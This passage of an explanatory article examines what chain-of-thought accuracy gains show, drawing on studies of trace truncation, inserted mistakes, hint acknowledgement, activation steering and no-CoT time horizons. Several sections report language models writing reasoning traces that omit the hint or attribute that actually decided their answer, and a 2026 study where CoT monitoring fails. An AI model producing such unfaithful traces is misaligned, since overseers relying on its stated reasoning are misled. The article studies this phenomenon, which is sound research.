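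The effect is much larger when a tester switches the reasoning off. *LogicIF* (2025) reports results for 21 models on LogicIFEval, a test of instructions with complicated logic. It includes two reasoning models with and without their thinking mode, in which the model writes a long reasoning trace before its reply:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference (points) | Share of the distance to 100% |
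|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 43.9% | 69.7% | 25.8 | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.9% | 30.5% | 21.6 | 24% |

Both differences are several times larger than any gain Mistral-7B could plausibly have made. The type of task partly explains this, because following an instruction with complicated logic is mostly execution, where Sprague et al. found the benefit of chain-of-thought. Training probably contributes too, because developers trained these models, unlike Mistral-7B, to make good use of a long trace.

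Thinking raised the two models' accuracy by amounts only about 4 points apart, but it eliminated nearly twice as large a share of Claude-4-Sonnet's errors as of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B's accuracy more than tripled with thinking on, but it was still below Claude-4-Sonnet's accuracy with thinking off.

These figures differ from the leaderboard's accuracy gains, which are measured against direct answers that leave no room for written steps. In this test, a model with thinking off could still write out some steps in its ordinary reply, and every model could generate up to 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The two models might have gained even more against the leaderboard's stricter baseline.

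*LogicIF* also reports 85.0% for OpenAI's gpt-5, a reasoning model, and 20.7% for GPT-4o, an older non-reasoning model. This 64-point gap is much weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than the smaller differences in the table, because gpt-5 also improved in many other ways. Qwen3-32B is more useful for extending the leaderboard. It is an open-weight model that can run with reasoning on or off, so Logikon's method of comparing a model with itself would still work.

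## What does a gain show about how much the reasoning contributes?

Saying that written reasoning contributes to an answer can mean that it raises accuracy, that it changes the answer, or that it truthfully shows how the model reached the answer. The Open CoT Leaderboard tests only whether the reasoning raises accuracy.

In the puzzle about the four talks, a model might answer "Karl" when it responds directly and "Theo", the correct answer, after writing a trace. The trace then improved its answer. Another model might answer "Theo" both times, so its trace did not change the answer, even if every step in it is sound. A third might choose "Theo" only because the puzzle mentions that name first, and then write plausible steps that lead to it. Its trace would look as good as the others but would not show how the model chose.

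### Small gains with many changed answers

A gain near zero can mean that traces rarely change an answer, or that they correct about as many answers as they make wrong. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how much a 175-billion-parameter model relied on its traces in eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including LogiQA, which is also on the leaderboard.

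In one test, they cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue the trace from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the text they removed or altered. The table below covers four of the eight sets. Its last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or the mistake.

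| Question set | Direct answering | With reasoning trace | Accuracy gain | Changed by cutting the trace | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | +15.3 | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | +1.0 | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | +0.8 | 2% | 7% |

The gains on LogiQA and ARC Easy are almost the same, but cutting the trace changed about a quarter of the answers on LogiQA and almost none on ARC Easy. A one-point gain on LogiQA therefore shows neither that the reasoning had no effect on the answers nor that it was good. The model got fewer than half of the LogiQA questions right, and when a model gives several options similar probabilities, almost any added text may change its answer.

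Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared eight newer models on nine datasets, including the leaderboard's three LSAT sets with the same numbers of questions. They tested instruction-tuned models, reasoning models and distilled models, which developers train to imitate the traces of a stronger reasoning model.

| Type of model | Models | Answers changed by the trace | Average accuracy gain |
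|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 3 | 25% | +0.5 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 24% | +13.6 |
| Distilled | 3 | 65% | +29.8 |

The traces of the instruction-tuned models changed a quarter of the answers, for a net gain of half a point. The traces of the reasoning models also changed only 24 answers in 100, but the net gain was 13.6 points, so at most about 5 of those changes can have made a correct answer wrong.

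### Large gains and stated answers

A large gain shows that including the trace in the prompt helps, but not which part of the trace helps. Lanham and colleagues' model almost always stated its final answer in the last steps. If a trace on the leaderboard ends with "so Theo speaks last", the model can score well by copying the name, without using the earlier steps.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) measured how strong this effect is on school arithmetic problems. Putting errors into the last third of the trace lowered a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points when that third included the line stating the answer. After Garcia deleted just that line, errors in the same third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

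Garcia also gave models traces with correct steps and a wrong final line. Models with three to seven billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. Many models on the leaderboard had about seven billion parameters, so much of their use of traces during scoring was probably copying. However, Garcia tested instruction-tuned models on arithmetic, and base models may behave differently on logic questions.

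The steps can still be useful if they produce the name Theo and the scoring step only copies it. In Garcia's tests, the models had settled on their answer early in fewer than 5% of cases, so they seem to have worked it out while writing. To measure how much a gain depends on the stated answer, a researcher could delete that answer from the leaderboard's stored traces and score them again. If a gain of 10 points fell to 3, the other 7 would depend on the stated answer, though the model might still have needed the steps to reach it.

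Lanham and colleagues ruled out another explanation for the gain in their 2023 model, that the extra computation helps regardless of what the trace contains. They replaced the traces with rows of dots up to the length of the longest trace, and accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets.

A low gain is ambiguous too, because the same model writes the trace and then reads it. It may write poor steps, or it may write good ones and fail to use them. Swapping traces between models would help separate these causes. If Model A gained 1 point from its own traces but 8 from another model's, the problem would be how it writes steps. If it gained 1 point from each, the problem would more likely be how it uses them.

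### Mistakes inserted into the traces of reasoning models

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) adapted the inserted-mistake test to six open-weight reasoning models, four of them distilled. They added a step that misstated the answer options, for example by moving every option down one letter, and let the model continue its trace. A model that adopts the new letters should end on a different letter, while one that rejects the step should keep its original conclusion.

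The models' conclusions matched whether they had accepted or rejected the false step in only 46 to 58% of cases on hard science questions and 49 to 68% on factual questions. In the other cases, a model might accept the new letters but still answer with the old one. Another language model judged whether the models had accepted or rejected the step, so some of these mismatches may be due to its errors.

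The wording of the false step also mattered. On the science questions, QwQ-32B handled shifted letters consistently in 69% of cases when the step looked like a revision of earlier reasoning, compared with 40% when it looked like an ordinary next step. A reasoning model can therefore benefit greatly from its trace as a whole while ignoring individual steps.

### Whether a trace shows how the model chose

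To test whether traces are truthful, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to the questions. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another was a line of data that appeared to contain the answer. When the model switched to the suggested option, they checked whether the trace named the hint as a reason.

After correction for random switches, the instruction-tuned models acknowledged the hint in 0 to 11% of cases, depending on the model, hint and dataset. The reasoning models did so in 33 to 72% of cases, and the distilled models in 0 to 51%. Even at the highest rate, the traces left out a decisive reason more than a quarter of the time.

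Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. In some distilled models, this probability rose during traces that never mentioned the hint, so an untruthful trace still guided the model towards its answer. In QwQ-32B, the probability started high and stayed flat even when the trace mentioned the hint, so a trace that was truthful about the hint had little influence on the answer.

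For the distilled models, much of the rise came at the end of the trace, often in the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. Garcia's results suggest that the probability may instead jump because the last step states the answer.

Cutting a trace short is a poor test of whether it is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares the results of tests that cut traces short or insert mistakes with labels that mark individual traces as faithful or unfaithful. On logic questions, agreement beyond chance ranged from −15% to 13% for cutting and from 6% to 30% for inserting mistakes, where 100% would be perfect agreement.

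A trace isn't guaranteed to be truthful either, even when the model needs it to reach an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a patient's sex strongly influenced difficult medical diagnoses, but the traces almost never mentioned it.

The steps may also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that on the hardest of a set of school mathematics problems, 31.6% of a model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved 82% of problems like those in their training. These results show that a correct answer is weak evidence of correct steps. They don't show that an invalid trace helps, because neither result measures a gain in accuracy.

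### Correct answers with a tenth of the text

If a model needs its written steps, it should not be able to do as well without them. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested this by changing a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at one layer for one position in the text. They proceeded as follows for each question:

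1. Have the model write a reasoning trace, and record its hidden state at every word or word fragment.
2. Prompt the model to answer directly, but replace its last hidden state before the answer with one of the recorded states. Check the answer against the answer key, and repeat this for every recorded state.
3. Average the states that led to the correct answer (*c*⁺) and those that did not (*c*⁻).
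4. Calculate a direction, *d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5 × *c*⁻. Subtracting part of *c*⁻ removes some of what the two averages have in common.
5. Prompt the model to answer directly again, turn its last hidden state once so that it points along *d*, and let the model write.

The table shows mean accuracy over 25 tasks and the average number of tokens that the model wrote.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens |
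|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Turned along the question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Turned along the average direction for the task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |
| Turned towards *c*⁻ | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |

On puzzles about the order of five objects, which resemble the one about the four talks, Llama's accuracy was 37% when it answered directly, 51% with chain-of-thought and 86% with the question's own direction.

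The model could not reach the 85% on new questions, because the second step uses the right answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried an average of about 185 states per question on Llama and sorted them with the answer key. Neither the average direction for a task nor a direction they predicted from the direct prompt alone brought any improvement. So far, finding a useful direction takes both a full trace and the answer key.

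The direction might contain the answer itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed the state at layer 29 of Llama's 32, where the model has nearly finished computing its next word. On true-or-false logic expressions, turning the state towards *c*⁻ reduced accuracy to 7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Being wrong that consistently on a true-or-false question takes as much information about the answer as being right. But replies without a readable answer also counted as wrong, which may explain part of the drop.

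The arithmetic results are better evidence that the direction can start a real computation. On school arithmetic problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% with direct answering to 86%, about the same as with chain-of-thought. It still wrote out short calculations, using 39 tokens on average instead of 179.

The experiment therefore shows that a long trace is not the only way to reach these answers. It does not show that the model could find the shorter way without first writing the long trace, or that it could do multi-step arithmetic with no written steps. So the leaderboard's direct-answer accuracy measures how well a model does when told to answer at once, and the model may be able to do much better from a better internal state. Both models are small and instruction-tuned, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

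### A rising baseline

The accuracy gain also depends on how well a model answers directly, which newer models do much better. The table shows accuracy with direct answers and with a reasoning trace. DeciLM-7B's figures are averages from the leaderboard's February 2024 file, and the others come from Lewis-Lim and colleagues.

| Model | LSAT analytical reasoning | LSAT logical reasoning | LSAT reading comprehension |
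|---|---|---|---|
| DeciLM-7B (direct answering only) | 20% | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27% → 26% | 64% → 65% | 73% → 70% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23% → 51% | 18% → 54% | 17% → 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% → 89% | 85% → 91% | 86% → 89% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is about the same size as DeciLM-7B, but its direct accuracy is more than twice as high on two of the three sets. Some of the difference may come from contamination or instruction tuning. The scoring may also contribute, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the probabilities of option letters rather than full option texts.

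A low baseline can make a gain misleading. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 45 points on reading comprehension, mainly because it did no better than guessing when it had to answer directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 3 points, but it was still the more accurate of the two when both used their traces, at 70% against 62%.

Researchers have begun to track direct answering with the no-CoT time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time without chain-of-thought. Estimates from 2026 put it at roughly 0.9 minutes for GPT-4o and 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The horizon doubles about every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. A language model estimated many of the human times behind these figures. With measured times only, the doubling time is similar, at 349 days, but the uncertainty range extends to more than five years.

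According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models get better at reasoning without a trace as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction. Developers train base models to predict text better, so the baseline will probably keep rising.

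LSAT test-takers have about a minute and a half per question, which lies between the horizons of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. To see what this does to the gain on a fixed test, suppose that a model with a time horizon of *H* minutes solves this share of questions that take a person *L* minutes:

accuracy = *H* / (*H* + *L*)

For reasoning models that can write out their reasoning, the evaluation organisation METR's trend has the horizon doubling about every 182 days, or twice as fast. Whenever the horizon without a trace doubles, the horizon with one therefore quadruples. Here are four successive hypothetical models on questions of 1.5 minutes:

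| Horizon without a trace | Horizon with a trace | Direct answering | With reasoning trace | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 min | 6 min | 33.3% | 80.0% | +46.7 |
| 1.5 min | 24 min | 50.0% | 94.1% | +44.1 |
| 3 min | 96 min | 66.7% | 98.5% | +31.8 |
| 6 min | 384 min | 80.0% | 99.6% | +19.6 |

The gain falls by more than half, although written reasoning improves faster than direct answering throughout. The test has become too easy to show the improvement.

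Models move along this curve faster on some real question sets than on others. Qwen3-32B has little left to gain on logical reasoning and reading comprehension, where it answers about 85% of questions correctly without a trace. On analytical reasoning it still gains 57 points, because its direct accuracy is only 32%. When a gain shrinks from one model to the next, the accuracy with traces helps to show why. If that accuracy has risen, direct accuracy has risen by more. If it has fallen while direct accuracy stayed the same, the newer model is either writing worse traces or making worse use of them.
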